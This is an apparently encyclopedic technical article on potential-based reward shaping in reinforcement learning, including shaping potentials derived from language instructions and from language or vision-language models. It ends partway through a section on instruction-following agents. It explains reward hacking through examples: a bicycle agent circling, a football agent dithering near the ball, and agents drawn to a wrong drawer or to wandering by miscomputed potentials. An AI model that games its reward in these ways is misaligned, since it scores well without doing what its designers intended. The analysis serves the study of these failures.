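# Potential functions from language instructions and language models in reinforcement learning

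## Reward shaping and the policy-invariance theorem

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to those the task provides, so that the agent has some guidance long before it first succeeds. These extra rewards can easily change what the agent ends up learning to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that the best behaviour stays the same if the extra rewards equal the change in a "potential", a number that the designer assigns to each state of the task. Since 2019, researchers have increasingly derived shaping rewards from natural language, at first from written instructions and later from the judgements, code and plans of large language models.

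### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the current state s, takes an action a and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. R assigns a numerical reward to that transition. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and an episode is a trajectory that ends, for instance when a robot has opened a drawer or time runs out.

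The agent's objective is the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and a task can have several. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of γ with a line of three cells between two exits, only one of which gives a reward. With γ = 0, only the move into the rewarded exit has any value. With γ = 1, both directions have the same value in the middle cell, because the agent can still turn round and reach the rewarded exit later. With γ = 0.9, the shortest path to that exit has the highest value.

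The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from s onward. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s. An agent that has the optimal Q-values can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

The task's own reward, or base reward, is often sparse, meaning zero on almost every step. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses tasks that give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal state and 0 for everything else. Every failed attempt then has the same return, so the agent learns no more from a near miss than from an attempt that got nowhere near the goal, and its first success must come by chance. Even after a success, the agent has to work out which of its many actions contributed.

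### How shaping goes wrong

Shaping comes from animal training. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) give the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. A trainer who waits for the dog to complete the whole task may never give it a treat, so the trainer rewards it for entering the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. For a software agent, the designer typically adds an extra reward F to the original reward R and trains the agent on the sum R + F.

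The best-known failure comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their agent had to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on half of each circle and received no penalty on the other half.

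*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the problem with a row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step to the right, a step right and a step back left together give 2 − 1 = 1, and without discounting the agent can keep collecting that reward forever. Subtracting 3 for every step to the left fixes this, because the two steps then total −2, as they did before shaping.

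### The theorem

The potential form generalises that repair. The designer picks a function Φ that gives each state a number, usually meant to express how promising the state is, and pays

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on each transition. Under the theorem of Ng and colleagues, every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and the other way round. Nothing in the theorem requires Φ to be accurate or even sensible.

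The reason is a cancellation. Over three steps, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁). The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂). What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, carries out the sum for a trajectory of any length n:

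shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The agent has not yet acted in s₀, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. It changes the return without changing which policy is best, just as a casino's entry fee leaves a player with less money but doesn't change the best way to play.

The end term γⁿΦ(sₙ), however, depends on the agent's actions, because they influence which state the agent ends up in. The term shrinks to zero if the task runs forever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In episodic tasks it may not, and Grześ shows that the designer has to set Φ to zero wherever an episode ends. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) accordingly states the 1999 result for MDPs that run forever or have an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave.

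A second route to the theorem goes through the Q-values. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal Q-values, as Klassen does, gives

Q*(shaped)(s, a) = Q*(original)(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the Q-value of every action available in s, so the ranking of the actions does not change. The identity also holds for the Q-values of any fixed policy, so a policy that fell short of the optimum by 0.1 before shaping still falls short by 0.1 afterwards. This matters in practice because training rarely produces an exactly optimal policy.

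### What the converse covers

The 1999 paper also contains a converse, and *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, reprints the theorem with both halves. If F is not the difference of any potential, then there exist transition probabilities and a base reward for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R. This shows only that such an F does damage in some task, which may not be the task at hand. The abstract by Ng and colleagues contains the same reservation, "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

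An agent chooses between two buttons that lead to the same next state. The left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0, and a designer adds a bonus of 5 for pressing left. No potential function could produce this bonus, because potential-based shaping depends only on the states before and after the press, which are the same for both buttons. The bonus doesn't change the optimal choice here, because left was already better. If the base rewards were swapped, the same bonus would make the wrong button optimal.

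Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes are harmless in one given MDP. A new reward R′ keeps the same set of optimal policies if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for precisely those actions that were optimal under the old reward. (E is the average over the possible next states, and Ψ plays the part of the new optimal value function.) This class is much wider than potential shaping. But to check the condition one must already have the optimal actions, and a designer who has those hardly needs to train an agent. Potential shaping requires no such information: Skalse and colleagues note that it preserves the optimal policies in every MDP, as does multiplying the reward by a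 positive constant. For a designer who doesn't have the task's dynamics or its solution, the potential form is therefore the safe way to add a reward.

### A loop near the ball

Murphy describes a football agent that earns a bonus for making contact with the ball and may learn to touch and release it repeatedly, without trying to win. Parr describes the same agent "vibrating" next to the ball.

Suppose there are three states. In A the agent is one step away from the ball, in B it is at the ball, and in G it has scored and the episode is over. From B the agent can either step back to A or shoot, and a shot always goes in. Scoring gives a base reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. One designer adds a naive bonus of 1 for each arrival at the ball. Another sets Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(A) = Φ(G) = 0. In the second design, stepping up to the ball adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and stepping away adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The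 discounted returns are as follows.

| Behaviour | Base reward only | With naive bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A: go to the ball and shoot | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| From A: step to the ball and back for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |
| From B: shoot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| From B: step away and back for ever | 0 | 4.74 | −1.00 |

With the naive bonus, dithering has a higher return than scoring from either starting point. With the potential, one lap from A adds 0.9 and then, one step later, subtracts 1, which is discounted to 0.9, so the lap's total is zero. Starting from B, both returns in the last column are lower than the unshaped ones by Φ(B) = 1, so shooting still returns 1 more than dithering.

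The first designer could make the bonus work by increasing the reward for goals, but that reward would have to exceed 4.74, or almost 50 if γ were 0.99. These thresholds support Parr's description of such rewards as "hard to balance". The right scale depends on the discount factor and on how fast the agent can go round the loop, which nobody can know in advance in a realistic task.

The theorem's guarantee applies to whole trajectories, and a single loop can still produce a positive shaping reward when rewards are discounted. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, says in effect that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the shaping. Without discounting, this is exact. With discounting, a loop of k steps from s back to s adds (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive whenever Φ(s) is negative. Negative potentials are common, since minus the distance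 to the goal is a natural choice. For example, an agent that stands still forever at Φ = −10 with γ = 0.9 collects 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that walks from the same state to a goal with Φ = 0 also collects a discounted total of 10, because both totals equal −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore gives standing still no advantage over walking, and the base reward alone determines which is better.

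### A potential as a first guess

The theorem concerns the policies that are optimal at the end of learning. It leaves open how the agent gets there, and on this Wiewiora proved a useful equivalence. His setting is Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each transition it moves Q(s, a) by a fraction α (the learning rate) of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

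where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

One learner starts with a table Q₀ and receives potential-based shaping rewards. A second receives no shaping, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). On the first transition, both learners' errors contain the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which comes from the shaping reward in the first learner and from the table entries for s′ and s in the second. The errors are equal, so the updates are equal, and by induction they remain equal as long as both learners see the same experience. Their tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s. Any rule that chooses actions by comparing Q-values within a state gives identical behaviour for both learners, including the greedy rule and the common exploration rules that mix in random actions.

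A fixed potential is a starting guess for the value function. The ideal guess is the optimal value function, Φ = V*, which makes every state's optimal shaped value zero. Parr points out that value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes all state values, then finishes in one pass if it starts from zero. As Klassen describes them, the potentials in the 1999 experiments were rough estimates of V*. In a grid world where each move earns a reward of −1 and succeeds with probability 0.8, the estimate was minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a variant where the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, the potential also rose with each flag collected.

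A bad potential acts like a bad initial value estimate, and the damage depends on the direction of the error. If Φ assigns 5 to a dead end that is really worth 0, the agent goes there, finds nothing and lowers its estimate a little. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs 22 visits before the estimate drops below 0.5. These visits are wasteful, but each one reduces the error. If Φ instead assigns −5 to the only corridor that leads to the goal, and 0 everywhere else, a greedy agent avoids the corridor and gathers no evidence against the estimate unless random exploration takes it there.

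Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that if the initial Q-values lie below the optimal ones, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. Optimistic initial values reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments. Müller and Kudenko therefore somewhat understate the harm when they write that inaccurate labels in a potential only reduce the gain in learning speed. Learning can become slower than with no shaping at all, and if a policy takes exponential time to find, the agent will never find it in a realistic amount of training.

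Wiewiora's proof applies to tables of Q-values and a fixed potential. He extends it to related algorithms, but a neural network has no table to initialize with Φ, which is one reason designers still add the shaping reward explicitly.

### Potentials that depend on language

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly on the reward being optimised but fails to do what the designer wanted. The shaping reward caused it in the examples of the circling bicycle and the dithering footballer, but a badly chosen base reward can cause it too. Murphy gives the standard thought experiment of an agent that is rewarded for making paper clips and turns the whole world into a paper-clip factory. Potential-based shaping can't fix a bad base reward, because it preserves the policies that are optimal under that reward.

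For most of the history of reward shaping, people wrote the potential by hand, often as a distance or a count of subgoals. This is feasible in a grid world but much harder for a robot that sees only camera images. A language-conditioned potential Φ(s, ℓ) takes a text ℓ, such as the instruction "open the drawer", as a second input and scores how far along state s is with respect to that text. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, ℓ) − Φ(s, ℓ). As long as ℓ doesn't change during an episode, each text defines an ordinary potential, so the 1999 theorem applies.

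Müller and Kudenko obtain a potential function Φ from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. A person supplies a short description of the goal, the model picks which of two camera images is closer to it, and a smaller network learns Φ from many such choices. They deliberately use small, cheap models and accept that some choices will be wrong. If the learned score were used directly as the reward, the agent could learn to exploit its errors. Used as a potential, the same score cannot change which policies are optimal, provided that the theorem's conditions hold. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee assumes a potential that does not vary over time, whereas in current systems both the learner and the source of guidance keep changing during training.

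A hand-written distance is easy to inspect, but a language model's estimate of progress may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. The theorem allows any Φ, which raises the question of what problems an inaccurate one can cause.

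## Conditions a model's score must meet to keep the guarantee

The theorem holds even when the scores are badly wrong, because its proof requires only that leaving a state subtract exactly what arriving there added to the discounted sum. Training code can break this cancellation by omitting the subtraction, weighting the two amounts differently, or using a different score for each. Any amount left over acts as an ordinary bonus, with no protection against reward hacking.

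### Endings

The agent never leaves the last state of an episode, so no later term cancels γⁿΦ(sₙ). Suppose a robot has to open a particular drawer. This takes 10 steps, earns a base reward of 1 on the last step, and ends the episode. A similar-looking drawer is 2 steps away, and opening it ends the episode with no base reward. A vision-language model can't tell the two drawers apart and scores both final states at 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the returns are as follows, leaving out the −Φ(s₀) that both share.

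| Episode | Base return | Uncancelled γⁿΦ(sₙ) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer, 10 steps | 0.387 | 0.314 | 0.701 |
| Wrong drawer, 2 steps | 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

The optimal policy is now to open the wrong drawer. If the designer sets Φ to zero at both endings, opening the right drawer has a return of 0.387, compared with 0 for the wrong one. The shaping reward at the final step is then −Φ(sₙ₋₁), which removes whatever the agent had gained from high scores along the way. Better scores would not have been a reliable fix, because even if the model had given the right drawer a score of 1.0, its return would have been only 0.007 higher than the wrong drawer's.

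Grześ gives a similar example with two final states, one with a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The first gives the higher return whenever γ exceeds 10/99. He also corrects his own earlier suggestion to give no shaping reward on the last transition. That only moves the problem back one step, because it leaves the term γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁) in the sum. If the model scores the view just before each drawer opens at 0.8, the wrong drawer still gives the higher return, 0.720 compared with 0.697.

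Giving every final state the same non-zero potential C keeps the guarantee only without discounting. With discounting, this adds γⁿC to the return of an episode that ends after n steps, so a positive C rewards the agent for finishing early, whichever final state it reaches.

Grześ counts any state where a trajectory stops as terminal for that trajectory, even if it stops because of a step limit. His rule sets the potential to zero there, but the same state can keep its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it. The rule assumes that the learner gives the last state a value of zero, which is right if the time limit is part of the task. But many programs cut episodes off only for convenience, and their learning algorithm adds its own estimate of the value the agent would have collected afterwards. That estimate comes from shaped rewards, so it already includes −Φ(sₙ), and the usual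 potential must be kept to cancel that term. Setting Φ(sₙ) to zero would leave an error of −γΦ(sₙ) in the learning target. The potential at a cut-off should therefore be zero exactly when the learner treats the value there as zero.

Zeroing the final potentials also has a drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task whose only reward is for reaching the goal. With zero final potentials, all finite episodes that miss the goal have the same return, so a near miss again earns no more in total than a complete failure. The shaping still helps an algorithm that learns from value estimates at each step, but not one that compares whole episodes. The paper leaves the final potentials non-zero, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. If the potential comes from a fallible model, this can again lead the agent to the wrong drawer.

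### One discount factor

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, state explicitly that the γ in the shaping reward must be the one in the agent's update rule. In code these are often two separate settings. Let the shaping reward use γ, and let the agent discount its rewards by β. Arriving at sₖ then adds βᵏ⁻¹γΦ(sₖ), leaving subtracts βᵏΦ(sₖ), and the difference is

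βᵏ⁻¹(γ − β)Φ(sₖ).

Each state after the first keeps this weight. An agent that moves straight to a state with potential Φ and stays there forever collects a total of (γ − β)/(1 − β) × Φ, apart from the usual −Φ(s₀). The denominator is small when β is close to 1, so even a small mismatch between γ and β can have a large effect. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.95, this term is 0.8Φ. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.999, it is −9Φ, which gives the agent a strong reason to avoid states that the model scores highly.

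The most tempting mismatch is to reward plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which amounts to setting γ = 1. Grześ notes that this form does not generally preserve the optimal policies when the agent discounts. Standing still gives no reward, but an agent can profit from entering a high-scoring state and leaving it later, because the loss on leaving is discounted more than the gain on entering. An agent that moves from a state scored 0 to one scored 0.9 and returns after m steps keeps 0.9 × (1 − βᵐ). With β = 0.9, this is 0.09 after one step and 0.59 after ten.

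If the wrong drawer in the drawer example no longer ends the episode, and every other state scores zero, then walking to the wrong drawer and staying there forever returns 0.81 under plain progress, while opening the right one returns only 0.387. Under the correct form, arriving at the wrong drawer adds 0.729 to the return, and each further step of waiting subtracts 0.09 before discounting. After discounting, these penalties add up to 0.729, so the total return is zero.

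If the agent doesn't discount, the correct shaping reward is the plain difference in potential between successive states. Some methods for training language-model agents deliberately use a different discount in the shaping reward from the agent's own.

### Scores that depend on history or on actions

The 1999 theorem assumes a potential that depends on the state alone. A model that scores a video clip, or a written log of what the agent has done so far, needs more than the current state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the potential to the history hₜ of all states visited up to time t and pays

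F = γΦ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ).

The same cancellation occurs when the score depends on a history, because each history's score enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Treating the history as a larger state is called state augmentation. This larger state has to contain everything the score depends on. If a model scores the last 16 camera frames, those 16 frames are the state, and the code has to subtract the score of the same 16 frames on the next step. If the code instead scores a new clip that starts when the agent leaves that state, the two scores differ and the difference stays in the return.

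Bahrpeyma uses this idea to distinguish two kinds of potential that both appear to change. A potential that depends on the current step of a plan is a fixed function of a larger state, so the original theorem covers it. This includes switching from one subgoal to the next, provided the state includes the current subgoal. If the potential's parameters are revised during training, a separate argument is needed.

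A score for actions, such as a model's rating of "pull the handle" in the current state, causes a different problem. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed two ways of using a potential Φ(s, a). Their look-ahead advice pays γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The sum still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s, a) for the very action that the agent is choosing:

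Q(shaped)(s, a) = Q(original)(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

Suppose pulling is worth 1.0 and pushing 0.6, and the model correctly prefers pulling, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Shaping subtracts each score from the action's value, which leaves 0.1 for pulling and 0.5 for pushing, so an agent that picks the highest shaped value pushes. The agent therefore has to add the score, Φ(s, a), back whenever it chooses an action.

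Look-back advice avoids this problem by adding the reward Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ, where s₋ and a₋ are the previous state and action. From any moment onward, the discounted sum of these rewards is −Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ. The agent can no longer influence this value, so the ranking of its current actions doesn't change.

Designers would often prefer to write an ordinary bonus and have an algorithm find the potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. While the agent learns, the algorithm learns Φ(s, a) as a value function for the negative of the advice reward A. They argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent needn't add anything back.

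Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in this argument. The term to add back at time t is the current Φₜ(s, a), not its starting value of zero, which is right only for the first step. Once Φ has converged, Φ(s, a) equals −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals A(s, a) and the agent is still training on the raw advice.

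A test in a two-by-two grid confirmed this, with a reward of 1 at the goal and advice that gave a reward of 1 for moving away from it. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method failed to converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration didn't help. Agents that added Φₜ back did converge. But when the advice was good, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ more and more negative, so the latest value, which the agent adds, is lower than the earlier values used in its rewards. This biases the agent against the advised actions.

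Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the reward unchanged. Their agent learns ordinary Q-values, adds a bonus for advised actions only when choosing an action, and reduces the weight of that bonus to zero over a set number of episodes. This worked with both good and bad advice, but they chose the decay speed knowing which kind of advice the agent had. In the small grid, the best setting was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know how reliable a model's ratings are has to guess this setting.

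*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes et al., 2024) takes a different approach to intrinsic motivation, which means bonuses that come from the training program itself, usually for reaching unfamiliar states. As Bahrpeyma describes the method, the agent receives each bonus as usual, then loses the entire discounted total on the last step of the episode, so the bonuses in every episode sum to zero. The method requires that the bonus at each step not depend on later actions.

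The final deduction that cancels the bonuses has to make up for discounting, so it can be very large. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 0.1 on every step, it is 1.7 for an episode of 10 steps and about 34,000 for one of 100 steps. Generalized Reward Matching, a later method from the same group, can spread the deductions over the episode. Canceling a bonus of 0.1 one step later takes a deduction of only 0.11.

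The group's third method, in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, uses the learner's value estimates to adjust a bonus so that it can't change which actions are best. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, this method kept the benefit of the bonuses, while the earlier conversions did no better than exploration without them. But its guarantee depends on those value estimates, which are uncertain during training. A designer could apply any of these conversions to a language model's step-by-step scores.

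### Noise

Language models often give different answers to the same question. Lin (2025) notes that methods that replace human feedback with language model feedback perform poorly when the models hallucinate, and instead applies the noisy feedback through a potential-based shaping function. How much this helps depends on the kind of error.

An error that is a fixed function of the state is simply part of Φ and cancels with it.

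Random error matters if the code queries the model twice about the same visit, once on arrival and once on departure. Write the two scores as Φ(sₖ) + eₖ and Φ(sₖ) + dₖ. The discounted sum of shaping rewards then keeps a term γᵏ(eₖ − dₖ) for every state visited. If both errors average zero in every state, so does this term, and shaping still changes every policy's expected return by the same constant. However, the agent has more noise to average out. For independent errors with standard deviation σ and γ = 0.99, the noise in the return of a long episode has a standard deviation of about 10σ. With σ = 0.1, that is as large as the reward for reaching the goal.

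The program can fix this with little computation by storing the score when the agent enters a state and subtracting the same number when the agent leaves. The error then cancels along with the potential, and only the error in the first state's score remains.

Errors that depend on the context of the question are more dangerous, because they may not average out. Suppose a program shows the model two images, from before and after a step, and asks for a score for each. Suppose the model tends to score the second image 0.02 higher, a bias too small to notice in a handful of test scores. Each state is the second image when the agent arrives and the first when it leaves, so each arrival adds 0.02γ of extra reward. With γ = 0.99, an agent that keeps moving forever collects 1.98 from this bias alone. An agent that reaches the goal in 10 steps gets 0.91 from the base reward and 0.17 from the bias,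 or 1.08 in all, so the optimal policy is now to wander forever.

Scoring each image separately, with the same prompt when the agent arrives at a state and when it leaves, removes such a bias. Averaging several answers to the same prompt does not reduce it.

### Potentials that change during training

For years, some researchers believed that the agent could not settle on a policy until the potential had stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko showed that this isn't necessary. They add the time to the potential and pay

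F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. The return changes by −Φ(s₀, t₀) and nothing else, as long as the end of the episode meets the condition above. They tested agents with random potentials that never settled down. Random potentials don't break the theorem, because each visit still gets one number, which the program uses twice.

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values doesn't hold for a changing potential, because the initial Q-values are set before the later changes are known. In tasks with several agents, the guarantee covers only the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Shaping preserves these equilibria but can change which one the agents reach.

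The theorem requires the right pairing of old and new potentials. If the program revises Φ between steps t and t + 1 but computes each shaping reward with a single version, arrival in sₜ₊₁ uses the old version and departure the new one. The leftover is

γᵗ⁺¹[Φₜ(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁)].

This term is positive if the revision lowered the state's score. Changing the potential only between episodes avoids the problem.

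Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 theorem to justify improving their vision-language potential throughout training. But the theorem is about returns, and many algorithms learn from a replay buffer, which stores past transitions and their rewards. After a revision, old transitions still carry shaping rewards from the old potential. Suppose the score of a state s rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The shaping reward for leaving s then subtracts 0.2 in old transitions and 0.9 in new ones. If the agent mostly tried one action before the revision and another after it, the first action looks better by up to 0.7 just because its transitions are older.

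Recomputing the stored rewards after each revision removes this difference. Bahrpeyma warns that the program must recompute both the arrival score and the departure score. Updating only the arrival score breaks the cancellation, whereas updating both gives a potential-based reward for the current Φ. The learner then faces a series of shaped tasks with different rewards but the same optimal policies, and no theorem establishes how well it copes with the changes.

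In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a language model keeps revising a potential. They wrote five features by hand for each task, such as how well the team covers its targets and how fast the agents move. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, weighted each feature between 0 and 5 based on an operator's instruction, and the potential was the weighted sum. The agents learned with QMIX, an algorithm that trains a team from a replay buffer. The buffer held 5,000 episodes.

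In one condition, the program got new weights from the language model at every episode. In a second, it moved the weights only a fifth of the way towards each new set from the model. In a third, it kept them fixed for long phases. The table gives the average percentage success rates over five runs of 100,000 episodes each.

| Weights | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging | StarCraft, 3 against 3 |
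|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4 | 0.1 | 98.8 |
| New every episode | 15.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| Smoothed | 86.7 | 95.9 | 99.9 |
| Frozen in phases | 84.1 | 94.4 | 99.8 |

In Simple Spread, where three agents must cover three landmarks within 25 steps, all five runs with new weights every episode dropped sharply, to between 11.7% and 18.0%. In Level-Based Foraging, where several agents must lift food together, even weights that changed every episode raised performance from near-total failure to success.

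Keddouri and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to the leftover term above, and conclude that a changing potential breaks the guarantee. But their weights changed only between episodes, so the potential was fixed within each episode and this term was zero. Their shaping was therefore potential-based up to the last step.

Simple Spread stops after 25 steps, and the paper doesn't mention setting the potential to zero at the last step. If it wasn't set to zero and the learner treated that step as terminal, each episode's return included 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78 of the final potential. Since the weights change every episode, the objective would too. The extra term could also explain some of the gain from smoothing, because a steady bonus for covering the landmarks at the end is close to the measure of success.

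Their other explanation, stale rewards in the buffer, is compatible with the 2012 theorem. The theorem concerns which policies are optimal, while the experiment measured what a particular learner achieved with rewards from up to 5,000 different sets of weights. But stale rewards don't seem to fully explain the result. Keddouri and colleagues repeated the test in the same set-up with VDN, a simpler algorithm that adds up the agents' values. Success was 80.0% without shaping and 75.2% with new weights every episode, a difference well within the spread between runs. In a single-run comparison of smoothing strengths, weights that moved a tenth of the way to each new answer ended at 42.0%, while weights that moved half of the way ended at 85.0%. If drifting weights were the main cause, the slower drift should have done better.

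Keddouri and colleagues also took a trained team with a success rate of 80.0%, fixed the weights to match one of three new instructions, and trained for another 5,000 episodes. Success fell to 0.5% or less with each instruction. Because the potential function no longer changed, it would have left the optimal policies unchanged if it had been set to zero at the end of each episode. Either the final potentials mattered, or the learner failed while adjusting its values to the new weights. They did not vary the buffer size or the update frequency, which they list as future tests. For now, the result is a good reason not to change a model's weights every episode with QMIX, but it doesn't show that the 2012 theorem fails.

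### Scale and offset

Multiplying a potential by 100, or adding 20 to it everywhere except at terminal states, leaves the optimal policies unchanged but can determine whether an agent learns anything within its training budget. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain why in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* by examining the first update. If all Q-values start at Q₀, the first visit to a non-terminal state raises the value of an action only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Otherwise the agent becomes less likely to repeat the action, even if the potential increased.

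An offset to Φ can correct a mismatch between the starting values and the rewards. Adding b/(γ − 1) to Φ adds exactly b to the reward on every step that doesn't end the episode. The starting values are neutral when b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the starting value and r is the base reward on an ordinary step. Tests in a grid world with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere combined three starting values with different offsets, and only the matching offset led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The potential in these tests was based on the true distance to the goal, so even an accurate potential was of little use with the wrong offset.

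The same pattern appeared with neural networks. In Mountain Car, an agent has to rock a car out of a valley and gets a reward of −1 per step. The agent solved the task reliably only with offsets of b = 0 and b = 1, and it did best with b = 1, the value the formula gives for Q₀ = 0. In Cart Pole, where the agent gets +1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, offsets above zero ruined learning.

A large offset changes the reward at the end of an episode, where the potential must stay at zero. With γ = 0.95 and a base reward of −1 per step, b = 1 lowers all other potentials by 20, so any ending adds about 20 to the last step's reward. This cancels over the whole episode, but the agent hasn't learned that at first. In some grid-world runs, the agent got stuck moving in and out of the cell where a time limit had once stopped it, while in others with the same settings it learned very quickly.

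The scale of Φ matters most on the step into the goal. If the goal reward is 1, the agent receives 1 − Φ(s) on that step, so Müller and Kudenko derive that Φ should lie between 0 and 1 when value estimates start at zero. If a model rates progress from 0 to 100 and the designer uses the rating unscaled, an agent that steps from a state rated 90 into the goal receives −89. The agent received the 90 on earlier steps, and the optimal policy still ends at the goal, but the agent first learns to associate reaching the goal with a large penalty.

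Discounting causes a further problem in slow tasks. When Φ is positive, the shaping reward is negative for any improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s). Suppose a task takes 500 steps, a model's score rises evenly from 0 to 1, by 0.002 per step, and γ = 0.99. Once the score passes 0.198, every further step forward earns a negative shaping reward, which covers about 80% of the task. Müller and Kudenko use a potential that grows exponentially with the score, so that the sign of the shaping reward depends only on the size of the improvement. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.99, improvements of about 0.003 or more earn a positive reward at any score, but the 0.002 improvements in this task would still earn a negative one.

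Clipping large shaping rewards, for example to the range from −1 to 1, can break the guarantee because the clipped rewards may no longer sum to zero around a loop. Suppose the potential rises by 1 on each of three steps and then falls by 3 in one step back to the start. Without discounting, the clipped rewards add up to 3 − 1 = 2 per lap, so the agent can keep collecting reward by going round forever. Dividing the potential by 3 before taking differences keeps the rewards in the same range and the lap's total at zero.

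## Potentials learned by matching behaviour to instructions

The first researchers to combine potentials with written instructions computed the potential from the correct solution to each instruction. Later researchers removed the need for the solution by training a network to predict whether an agent's behaviour fits a sentence. Such networks often give credit to behaviour that only partly follows an instruction. The harm this does depends on how the program converts the networks' scores into rewards.

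### Potentials computed from a known solution

In *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017) trained an agent to rearrange blocks on a board. The agent receives a camera image of up to 20 blocks and an instruction, such as to put the Toyota block to the right of the SRI block. At each step it either moves one block a short distance in one of four directions or stops, which gives 81 possible actions. A typical task takes about 15 steps. The base reward is 1 for stopping in the right position, −1 for stopping elsewhere or trying an impossible move, and a small negative amount for every other step.

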